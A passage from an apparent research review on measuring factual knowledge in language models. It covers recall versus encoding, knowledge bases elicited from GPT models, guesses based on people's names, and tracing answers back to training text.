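*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests models with WikiProfile, a set of questions about 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each fact. The researchers put every question to 13 models eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, and a second grader that used GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2% of the time on a sample.

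One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The article names the band before Paterson, so Paterson is the answer to the direct questions and the band is the answer to the reverse questions.

| What the questions test | The questions for this fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding (two questions) | Continue the article's text, which breaks off just before Paterson's name; read the same text and say who the bassist was |
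| Recall, direct (two wordings) | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recall, reverse (two wordings) | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition (four questions) | The four recall questions again, each with four answers to choose from |

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. The two definitions then differ in how much they ask of it:

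- The model has encoded the fact if it passes **at least one** of the two encoding questions without thinking.
- The model knows the fact if it passes **all four** recall questions.

A model might complete the article with Paterson's name and pass both direct questions, but usually answer "Deacon Blue" to one of the reverse questions. That model has encoded the fact but doesn't meet this definition of knowing it.

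The table gives results for five of the models, as shares of all the facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

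Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. In the Gemma family, a larger model had encoded far more facts, but it also had more that it could not recall. The researchers conclude that the strongest models now get facts wrong mostly because they can't retrieve facts they have stored.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the high encoding scores. The researchers chose facts that the preceding text does not reveal, and Gemma 3 1B, given the same text, could complete only 14% of them. A larger model would guess more accurately, but probably not well enough to score 98%.

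The size of the gap between encoding and recall is less certain, because the definitions create part of it. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and all four of four questions 66% of the time. Those figures are much like GPT-5's, even though every question is equally hard for the hypothetical model. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a test with eight recall questions per fact would have found more "lost" facts than one with four.

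#### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and no more than about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. The questions need only one step, so a model has little to deduce, and the researchers believe thinking mainly helps it find what it has stored.

With thinking, the Gemini and GPT-5 models became more consistent across their eight answers. This would not happen if thinking helped only by making answers more varied, which gives a model more chances to be right by luck. The Gemma models had not been trained to think, and the researchers only asked them to reason step by step. They were then more likely to be right at least once, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

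#### Reverse questions

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. This is a mild handicap compared with the almost total failure in the experiments on invented celebrities. One reason may be that other web pages state the same fact in the opposite order. Another is that some reverse questions contain extra clues, which the researchers added so that only one answer would be right. For example, a model asked which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival could name the film from its director alone, without having stored anything about the premiere.

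When the questions listed four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers infer that the models have the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. But as with the invented celebrities, a model could also succeed by recalling each listed band's bassist, because the article taught it the link from band to bassist.

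The wrong options may also have been easier to rule out. In the reverse question about Paterson, one of the four options is Friends Again, but the question excludes it by calling the founders former members of that band. In the direct question, two of the wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who did help form Love and Money.

#### Rare facts, and facts about people

The researchers compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the first group and 99.5% of the second. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. The researchers conclude that rare facts are stored nearly as well as popular ones but are much harder to recall. The uneven definitions matter here too, because an easy test on which everything scores close to 100% will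 hide differences that a strict test would show. Still, Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce a notable number of facts from seldom-read pages.

WikiProfile's answers include dates, places, organisations and works of art as well as people, so it does not test knowledge of people in particular. The researchers separated the results by type of answer only to check whether reverse questions were harder within each type. They found that they were, but they report no score for people.

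Every fact also needed a single right answer in both directions that would not change over time, which would exclude many questions about children, colleagues and co-authors. One check on whether the direct and reverse questions made a suitable pair removed 31.5% of the candidates. So the figure of 95% to 98% does not mean that GPT-5 has encoded nearly all the family ties in its training text.

### Asking a model for everything

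Prepared questions can only reveal facts that somebody thought to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started from one subject and took the rest from the model's own answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini for all the facts it could give about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples. They then asked about each name among the objects, and repeated this with the new answers. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asks for an empty list if the subject is unknown. The resulting database is called GPTKB.

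A list obtained this way is only a sample of what the model might say. When Hu and colleagues repeated the request about Bush 100 times, about half the runs gave around 21 claims and about a third gave around 38. Within the first group, two lists shared about two thirds of their claims. The model also had the option of leaving something out, but did not always use it. Its entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham was mostly right, but included an invented wife who shared his surname.

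#### 1.2 million persons

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Ten rounds of questions produced 100 million claims about 6.1 million subjects and cost about $14,000.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed the result in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. About 1.2 million of the subjects, nearly a fifth, are people. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of people GPT-4.1 has data about, but the count could be too high or too low. Some people appear under two names, namesakes share one entry, and an automated check could not confirm that 11.3% of all the subjects exist. The selection is also far from representative. Of the nationalities listed, 31.5% are American and 3.6% Indian, although the United States has 4.3% of the world's population and India has 18.2%. The English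 prompts may have added to this imbalance.

An automated judge rated 74.2% of the claims about persons as true, 6.5% as plausible and 19.3% as false. Only locations did better among the seven domains in the audit. This accuracy is well below that of a reliable reference work, but far higher than a model could achieve by merely stringing names together.

However, many of these claims are easier to get right than the name of someone's mother. Each entry has to state what kind of thing its subject is, so "Ann is a person" counts as a claim. Occupation and nationality are among the most common relations in the database, and nationality can often be guessed from a person's name. The audit does not report accuracy separately for family relations.

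#### How far to trust the judge

The judge was another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which read five search results for each claim. In a separate check on GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues assessed 1,000 claims with a similar automated method and 100 by hand. The share of claims judged true was almost the same, at 75.5% with the automated method and 75% by hand. The share judged false differed more, at 19.5% and 14%, because the human assessors left more claims undecided. Two methods can also reach the same total while disagreeing about individual claims, so this is only moderate support for the judge.

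Search results are particularly unreliable for checking claims about private people. If the five results concern a different Ann Smith, the judge may reject a true claim or accept a false one. If Ann has almost no presence on the web, the judge may have no evidence to use.

The samples are small as well. Ghosh and colleagues report that 72.7% of claims about politics were true, 27.3% were false and none were merely plausible, and suggest that the model reflects polarised political debate. But those percentages match 8 and 3 claims out of 11. If the sample was that small, chance is enough to explain the absence of plausible claims.

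#### Marriages recorded on one side

A consistent database would record every marriage twice, once under each partner. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse claims and 23% of sibling claims have a matching claim under the other person. The earlier database from GPT-4o-mini did worse, with about 8,000 symmetric claims out of 318,000.

When a spouse claim has no counterpart, GPT-4.1 may have been able to supply it but left the marriage out of a short list. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 such claims. It gave the right name for 9%, returned nothing for 13%, and gave a wrong answer for the other 78%.

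The conclusion that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry" goes further than the test. GPT-4.1 may correctly treat marriage as symmetric and still be unable to name the husband of a woman who rarely appears in its training text. Some of the original claims were probably also false. If spouse claims were wrong as often as other claims about people, about 19 of the 100 had no true counterpart to recall.

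The 9% figure understates the model's general success rate, because the 100 claims came only from marriages it had recorded under one partner's name but not the other's. If it could supply 9% of the missing 84% when asked, it could produce the second half of roughly 24% of marriages. That is still poor, and the 78 wrong answers are more worrying than the failures to recall. When asked about someone whose marriage it had recorded under the partner's name, GPT-4.1 usually named the wrong person and seldom declined to answer.

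#### What the errors look like

Ghosh and colleagues also checked random claims by hand until they found 50 they could not verify as correct. Of these, 32 had a real subject but the wrong object, which was usually related to the subject. For example, one claim was that William McKinley represented Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented the 17th. Nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had a strange relation, probably because the researchers' software had merged relations with similar names.

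Errors of the first kind look like partial knowledge. A model that connects McKinley with Congress and Ohio has stored something about him, then filled in a likely district number. This kind of mistake is the hardest for readers to notice because everything around it is right.

More than 4,000 family claims switch from a fictional character to a real person or the reverse. For example, the play *Hamilton* has a character named Eliza Hamilton, who is married to the character Alexander Hamilton. When the researchers' program then queried GPT-4.1 about "Eliza Hamilton", the model described the historical woman. The program had given the model only a name, so this error comes more from the method than from the model.

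### Keeping namesakes apart

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a method that gives each subject a number and a short description as well as a name. When a new claim mentions "Zechariah", a model compares the claim with the descriptions of similar entries to determine whether this is one of them or somebody new. Later questions about that person include the description. The resulting database, GPTKB 2.0, contains 38.4 million claims from GPT-5.1, covering 1.6 million subjects. It separates nearly 132,000 subjects that share a name with another subject.

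Human checkers rated 94.5% of 200 sampled claims as true and 2% as false. An automated judge with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 claims as true. The figure for GPTKB v1.5 was 75%. Greater knowledge in the newer model may not explain the whole increase, because the questions also specified which person they were about and the judge had the description too.

The last change alone made a large difference. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) hid the descriptions from the judge in *GPTKB 2.0*, the share of the same claims it rated as true fell from 92.8% to 80%. Most of the apparent 17-point improvement could therefore come from telling the judge whom each claim was about. The older database's judge had only names, so its 75% was probably too low.

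People who share a name stand to gain most from this. When a user asks about "Ann Smith" without saying which one, a model has the same difficulty as the judge did, and its answer may be true of one Ann Smith but false of the one the user meant.

### Do models know less about obscure people?

Ghosh and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4.1's claims did not fall as the rounds of questions moved further from Vannevar Bush, even though fewer and fewer of the subjects had Wikidata entries. They took this as a sign that the model's knowledge "extends well into the long tail". WikiProfile, however, found that models recall facts from obscure pages much less often than facts from popular ones. Both studies tested GPT-4.1, so the disagreement can't be explained by one study using a better model.

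Chance could account for some of this result. Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 claims from each round. With three quarters of them true, the margin of error is 8 or 9 percentage points either way, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

Another explanation is that the studies measure different things. WikiProfile's questions come from Wikipedia, so they can include facts that a model would otherwise leave out. GPTKB contains only what the model states. Suppose that reliable sources give 50 facts about a film star and 20 about Ann. A model states 25 facts about the star, of which 20 are right, and 5 about Ann, of which 4 are right. It is 80% accurate about both, but it has supplied 40% of the facts about the star and only 20% of those about Ann. Questions written from the sources would expose that difference.

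Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured both quantities. They gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and compared the models' claims with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages about it. Precision is the share of a model's claims that these sources support, and coverage is the share of the sources' facts that the model's claims include. They point out that earlier methods for checking long answers measure only precision. FActScore (2023), for example, splits a text such as a biography into single claims and checks each against reference documents.

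For three of the models, they compared the least popular subjects with the most popular, judging popularity by how much Wikidata records about each:

| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular | Coverage, least popular | Coverage, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2% | 63.0% | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.1% | 54.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

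As the explanation predicts, GPT-5.4's precision hardly changes with popularity, while its coverage rises by more than half. DeepSeek's coverage and precision both rise, so its claims about obscure subjects are evidently less accurate as well as fewer. Llama gets so little right about anyone that popularity makes almost no difference.

These figures may also understate how accurate models are about obscure subjects. The judge, a version of Google's Gemma 4, had to find support for each claim in the documents, and obscure subjects probably have fewer good ones. When Giordano and Razniewski tested it, it accepted 91.5% of facts taken from the Wikipedia articles but only 56.2% of those taken from the other web pages. It was better at rejecting errors, accepting only 2.2% of facts whose object had been swapped with one from another subject. That test was easy, though, because randomly chosen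 objects are more obviously wrong than the related ones Ghosh and colleagues found in real errors.

#### What happens when a model has to say more

If models keep their precision high by choosing which facts to state, asking for more facts should lower it. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the number of claims suggested in the prompt, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 77.7% to 71–73%, and DeepSeek's fell from 68.6% to 49–55%.

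Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar trade-off between coverage and precision when it thought for longer. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at its lowest thinking setting and for 15 at its highest. Coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%.

Hu and colleagues' work on GPTKB 2.0 found that 86.5% of GPT-5-nano's claims were true when it was given no description of the subject, compared with 83.5% for the much larger GPT-5.1. But GPT-5-nano typically produced 8 claims per subject, while GPT-5.1 produced 47. A small model can match a large one on precision if it outputs only its most confident claims.

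The instruction in the GPTKB prompt to list only 5 or 10 facts about less popular subjects encourages models to select the facts in which they have the highest confidence. GPTKB's steady accuracy is therefore real, but it describes the claims that models select about obscure people. A user who wants to know who Ann's mother is needs that particular fact, even if the model has higher confidence in others.

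### People chosen at random

The people in GPTKB also came from the model's own output. Apart from Bush, each person got an entry only after appearing in the model's output about something else, which suggests the model had learned something about them. Giordano and Razniewski removed that advantage by drawing 100 people at random from Wikipedia, along with 100 subjects from each of nine other domains. All three models tested then scored lowest on people, on a measure that combines precision and coverage.

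| Model | Claims the sources support | Claims they contradict | Claims they don't settle | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.3% | 15.2% | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, twice as many as in any other domain. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, caused the empty lists. That may be part of the reason, but DeepSeek's results suggest that the people were also difficult subjects. DeepSeek reached almost the same coverage as GPT-5.4, and the sources supported only about a third of its claims about people, compared with two thirds of its claims about events.

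GPT-5.4 often makes no claims about such a person, but most of those it does make are right. DeepSeek's list contains more unsupported claims than supported ones. Some of the unsupported claims are surely true, since the sources contradict only 15%, but a user could not tell which ones from the list or from 20 web pages.

These results concern people who have a Wikipedia article of reasonable length. Most people have none, and neither this test nor WikiProfile includes them.

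#### Newer models do not always say more

Giordano and Razniewski also gave nine OpenAI models the same prompt for 200 subjects of all kinds. They combined precision and coverage into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, but with large swings on the way:

| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.135 |
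| GPT-5 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.417 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.443 |

Precision stayed between 75% and 88%, so the scores changed almost entirely because coverage changed. GPT-5.1 probably had not stored so much more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 probably had not then lost it. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo here, yet it had encoded 95% of the facts in WikiProfile. The two tests covered different subjects, but a gap that wide suggests that GPT-5's answers left out much of what it had stored. A short answer about a person is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored little about them.

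A long answer can be just as misleading. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, including a strait, a prize for digital art and a shipping agency, and used the same prompt, which tells a model to return nothing if it doesn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek made 1,944 claims about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 claims about 91. DeepSeek's average of 45 claims for each invented subject it described is close to the number the prompt suggests for a very popular subject. GPT-5.4's empty lists for real but unknown people suggest that models might return nothing more often when the subject is a person.

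## Telling recall from guesses based on a name

Some of the correct claims in GPTKB, such as those about nationality, may have been guessed from names, and a correct guess scores the same as a recalled fact. Suppose a test asks where Marco Rinaldi was born and what his native language is. A model that has learned nothing about him could answer "Italy" and "Italian" because his name sounds Italian, and it would probably be right both times. Because both answers come from the same guess, getting both right is hardly better evidence of knowledge than getting one right.

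### What a name can earn

Take an invented test that asks for the country of birth of 1,000 people. A simple rule gives the likeliest country for each kind of name:

| Name sounds | People | Rule's answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 200 | Italy | 160 |
| Japanese | 100 | Japan | 95 |
| French | 200 | France | 130 |
| English | 400 | United States | 200 |
| None of these | 100 | United States | 15 |

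The rule scores 60% with no information about any individual. If a model scores 75% on the same test, guessing could explain up to 60 of those 75 points. The model may still know more than the other 15 points suggest, because it may know some of the facts that the rule would guess. If it knows a share *k* of the birthplaces, regardless of the kind of name, and uses the rule for the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.60 = 0.75

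and *k* is 37.5%. Without that assumption, *k* could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. The 400 people for whom the rule is wrong are more informative. The rule scores zero on them, while a model that knows 37.5% of the birthplaces would get 150 right.

Real names also contain clues to nationality. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, used names from 99 nationalities in roughly equal numbers, so always guessing the same nationality would be right about 1% of the time. A simple classifier that had learned only which letter sequences go with which nationality identified the correct nationality for 48% of new names and the correct continent for 77%.

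GPT-4.1-mini scored 71% to 78% with three standard prompts, and 82% when it first had to recall famous people with the same or a similar name. These higher scores probably reflect some recalled facts, because the names belong to particular people who may appear in the model's training text. With one standard prompt, the model identified Claudio Nasco, a Cuban, as Italian. With the recall method, it answered "Cuban", which the name alone would hardly suggest.

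*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), a companion paper, lists reasons names mislead. "Lee" is common in Korea, China and English-speaking countries, families migrate and marry across borders, and the same name can be spelled several ways in Roman letters.

### Taking the guessable questions out

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) reported in *E-BERT* that BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

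The researchers then removed guessable questions from the test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. One filter deleted questions whose subject contains the answer, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. The other took each part of a person's name and had BERT complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___." It deleted a question if its answer was among BERT's top three completions.

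| Questions | BERT-base before filtering | BERT-base after both filters |
|---|---|---|
| All relations | 29.2% | 20.2% |
| Native language | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Birthplace | 21.1% | 9.8% |

Most of the overall fall came from the filter that removes questions whose answer is contained in the subject, which mainly affects products and places. The name filter applied to only a few relations but had a large effect on them. Judging by the question counts before and after filtering, BERT-base had answered about 92% of the deleted native-language questions correctly.

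BERT may have known some of the deleted facts even though it could also guess them, and the deleted questions may have been easier for other reasons. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that was given, in place of each name, a list of numbers learned from how Wikipedia mentions and links to the person. Its score on native languages fell only from 85.8% to 81.9% after filtering, so the deleted questions were much easier mainly for a model that was given the name.

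#### Wording and common answers

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked for guesses that don't depend on the name. They built a new test with the same 41 relations as the original, but made all the answers to each relation equally common. Always giving the most common answer would score under 2% on this test, compared with 22% on the original. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. It kept giving the same few answers. Its top five for each relation made up 52% of its predictions on average, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions.

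They also hid the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT-large's predictions from these prompts correlated at above 0.6 with its predictions when the prompt included the subject. The choice of wording could also raise scores without showing any more knowledge of the person. The prompt "X was born in Y" got 40.3% of people's work locations right, while "X used to work in Y" got 11.0%, because the usual completions of the birth sentence happened to match the test's common answers.

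Cao and colleagues also cast doubt on the gain that Adolphs and colleagues got from worked examples. They found that examples mainly helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a city, and didn't help it choose the right city. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* mentions that Dufter and colleagues similarly suspected that BERT picks whichever word of the right type is most similar to the subject.

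Cao and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are not reliable sources of facts. That seems fair, but a score of 16.5% is still about ten times what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Making all answers equally common also brings in more obscure places, so some of the drop may be due to harder facts.

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, avoided the problem of wording by leaving out the question. They pointed out that a prompt such as "X is elected Y" gives part of the answer away, because "elected" rules out positions such as professor. They gave models lists such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", from which a model can infer that a birth year comes next. Across four open models, this method extracted 61% of the facts on average, compared with 45% for prompts written by people. The lists still include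 the person's name, so the method does not prevent guesses based on it.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to distinguish guesses from recall by what happens inside a model. They collected examples of four kinds of prediction from GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. The questions covered seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, each in several wordings.

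| Kind of prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL | How the researchers selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" | A Wikipedia sentence, cut off where the next word is not a name or number |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from Ohio" (he was from Philadelphia) | A subject few people look up on Wikipedia; the answer is in the model's top three for only one wording |
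| Heuristic | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of Japan" | An invented subject; the answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and one cue explains it |
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore" | A subject many people look up; the answer is correct, is in the top three for at least five wordings, and no cue explains it |

The researchers checked for three signs that a model was guessing rather than recalling a fact. The answer might overlap with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The model might also give the same answer when asked where the name is common, or when "he" or "she" replaced the name. Only 191 facts passed every check for exact recall in GPT-2 XL, and 601 in the larger Llama. The researchers chose strict rules to get clean examples, so these counts don't estimate how much the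 models know.

The checks still missed some cues, such as surnames that suggest one famous person rather than a country. GPT-2 XL linked the invented names Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and Roch Chagnon with anthropology, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

#### How the signatures differ

The researchers tested what each prediction depended on by disrupting the model's internal representation of the subject, then restoring its internal states one at a time and measuring how much of the answer's original probability returned. For exact recall, the most important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. For guesswork and generic text, they were in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. For heuristics, no single location was decisive.

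In another experiment, Saynova and colleagues prevented the end of the prompt from drawing on the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It made little difference for heuristics, even those the name check had flagged. That is odd for answers that supposedly come from the name, and they say it needs more analysis.

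A small classifier given only the results of restoring the states identified the kind of prediction correctly 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly labelled 218 of 250 cases of exact recall, but also labelled 23 of 250 heuristics and 25 of 250 guesses as recall. The classifier is useful for studying groups of answers, but it makes too many errors to confirm that any single answer was recalled.

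The signature may instead indicate that a model is familiar with a name, whether or not it is recalling the fact in question. The researchers' examples can't separate familiarity from recall, because every case of exact recall concerns a real subject that many people look up and every heuristic case concerns an invented one. Researchers would also need cases where a model guesses about somebody famous.

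Studies that treat every correct answer as recall may include many answers that the model guessed or inferred from cues. Earlier research on where models store facts often used a set of 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that cues could explain 510 of these answers. They could check for name cues in 205 of the questions and found them in 175. When they mixed recalled facts, heuristics and guesses in equal numbers, the average result still looked much like exact recall.

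### Wrong answers about familiar people

Later work suggests that familiarity accounts for much of the signature. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is false, but training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together.

The researchers put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 8B and measured how much its predictions changed when it could not draw on the subject. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for right answers. By this measure, 1,406 wrong answers were associated and 7,381 were not.

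The model's internal activity looked much the same for associated errors as for right answers. Existing methods for detecting hallucinations from this activity ranked an associated error as more suspect than a right answer only 48% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. They did so for unassociated errors 86% to 93% of the time. Training the model to decline questions worked for 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

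Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, where 94% were unassociated errors. Internal activity may therefore help to identify baseless guesses about obscure people, but it is much less helpful when a model has learned something about a person and gets a detail wrong. Cheang and colleagues also counted every right answer as a stored fact, so some of their "facts" are probably lucky guesses from names.

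### A famous name in an unrelated text

A model can also produce a remembered fact when the task doesn't ask for it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and named them after 995 public figures. They asked three current models to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text didn't include the information. They repeated the task with invented names, names that shared only the figure's first name or surname, and names that differed from the figure's by one letter.

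When a text contradicted the famous person's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, the models never replaced its details with remembered ones. Other texts left out the person's occupation, age and country, as in "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". For these, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they could not determine the missing details. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. It never did so with the invented names.

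GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 labels for these three details that the text didn't support, and 354 of them were true of the public figure. Someone who checked these labels against a database would find almost all of them correct. The model had stored facts about Sheryl Crow the singer and attached them to another woman with the same name. Wang and Song didn't ask about relatives, but a model could attach a famous person's spouse or parents to a namesake in the same way.

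Sharing only a first name or a surname had no effect on these labels, and a one-letter difference had almost none. The models had instructions to rely on the text, though, so a surname could still influence a closed-book answer. All three models sometimes inferred gender from the name despite the instructions, even when the name was invented.

GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupations also depended on the prompt. It rose to 29.3% when the prompt offered a bonus for specific labels. It fell to zero when the prompt warned that the person might share a name with a public figure, or when the researchers replaced the name with "[PERSON]".

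### Controls for a test of knowledge

These studies suggest five controls. The table applies them to the question of where Marco Rinaldi was born:

| Control | What to do | What passing rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Ask about invented people with equally Italian-sounding names | Any name of this kind would produce the same answer |
| Similar names | Ask about Marco Ferri, Paolo Rinaldi and Marco Rinaldo | One part of the name, or a better-known person with a similar name, produces the answer |
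| Neutral subject | Ask where "this person" was born | The wording or the most common answer produces it |
| Base rates by group | Compare the model's score for Italian-sounding names with that of the best single guess for the group | Typical answers for the group explain the score |
| Facts that contradict the name | Ask about people with Italian-sounding names who were born elsewhere | The model is inferring the answer from the kind of name |

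A model passes the first three tests if its answer becomes much less likely when the name is changed or removed. It may fail even if it has learned the fact. If Marco Rinaldi was born in Italy, a model that has learned this will give the same answer as one that guesses from his name. Asking for something more specific than the name suggests, such as his town of birth, helps distinguish them.

Tests that use invented names need care. In a separate test with names alone, Wang and Song's three models claimed to recognise 5% to 20% of the invented ones. Some of these names may belong to real people, since the researchers had screened out only well-known ones. An invented name might also confuse a model for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing invented names with real ones made no consistent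 difference to accuracy when the surrounding text led to the answer, which is mildly reassuring. Researchers who audit what models say about private individuals also use invented names as a baseline.

Facts that contradict what a person's name suggests provide the most direct evidence of recall, because a guess based on the name would be wrong. But a model that answers incorrectly may still have stored the fact and given more weight to the name. A correct answer may also come from a loose association, like the one between Obama and Chicago. Asking about several relations with different answers helps detect this, since a model that relies on the association may give "Chicago" both for where Obama was born and for where he studied.

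None of these controls deals with two people who have exactly the same name, so in that case the question has to include another detail that identifies the person. The controls also can't show whether the fact was in the training text. Checking that requires searching the text.

### Why a mother's name is harder to guess

A person's name can narrow their nationality to a few likely countries, but it leaves thousands of possible mothers. Suppose 3% of women in the mother's generation have the most common first name, and 70% of mothers share their child's surname. Guessing that first name with the child's surname would be right about 2% of the time (0.03 × 0.70). If the test asks for the mother's surname at birth, and the best guess at that surname is right 1% of the time, the success rate falls to 0.03%.

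If a model correctly names the mothers of 20% of a group of little-known people, and guessing would earn 2%, then guessing explains at most about a tenth of its score. These figures are invented, but the contrast with the 60% for countries of birth would hold even if they changed a lot. A much lower score on mothers than on countries of birth can therefore be better evidence of stored facts.

A person's name can help a model guess part of a relative's name. Siblings often share a surname, as do many married couples, and when GPT-4o-mini invented a wife for Jorge Cham, it gave her his surname. Many Spanish speakers have a surname from each parent, so a child's full name contains part of the mother's. A Russian patronymic comes from the father's first name, so Ivan Petrovich's father is named Pyotr. A test that accepts a first name or surname alone would count such partial guesses as knowledge.

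Multiple-choice questions can also reward guesses based on a name. If only one of four women listed as Ann's possible mother has Ann's surname, a model can pick her without having stored anything about the family. The wrong options need to have that surname too.

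## Tracing answers back to the training text

Even when a name offers no clue, a model may produce a correct answer by a lucky combination of phrases. The most direct way to check is to search the training text for the answer. Researchers can do this only if the developer has published that text, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. The research group EleutherAI has also published the Pile, the collection of text it used to train GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia.

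### Searching trillions of words

OLMo-2's training text contains 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many to scan for every question. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index that avoids scanning by sorting every position in the text by the words that begin there, much as a dictionary orders its entries. All the places where the text reads "Ann's mother is" are therefore next to each other in the index, and the program counts them from the positions of the first and last. The index took about two days to build for 1.4 trillion tokens, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

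The same index can count how often two names appear near each other. *Counting Clues* (2025) reports that the names can be at most 1,000 tokens apart, and that the count is only an estimate if either name occurs more than 500,000 times.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used the index to build a tool that checks a model's whole answer in about 4.5 seconds:

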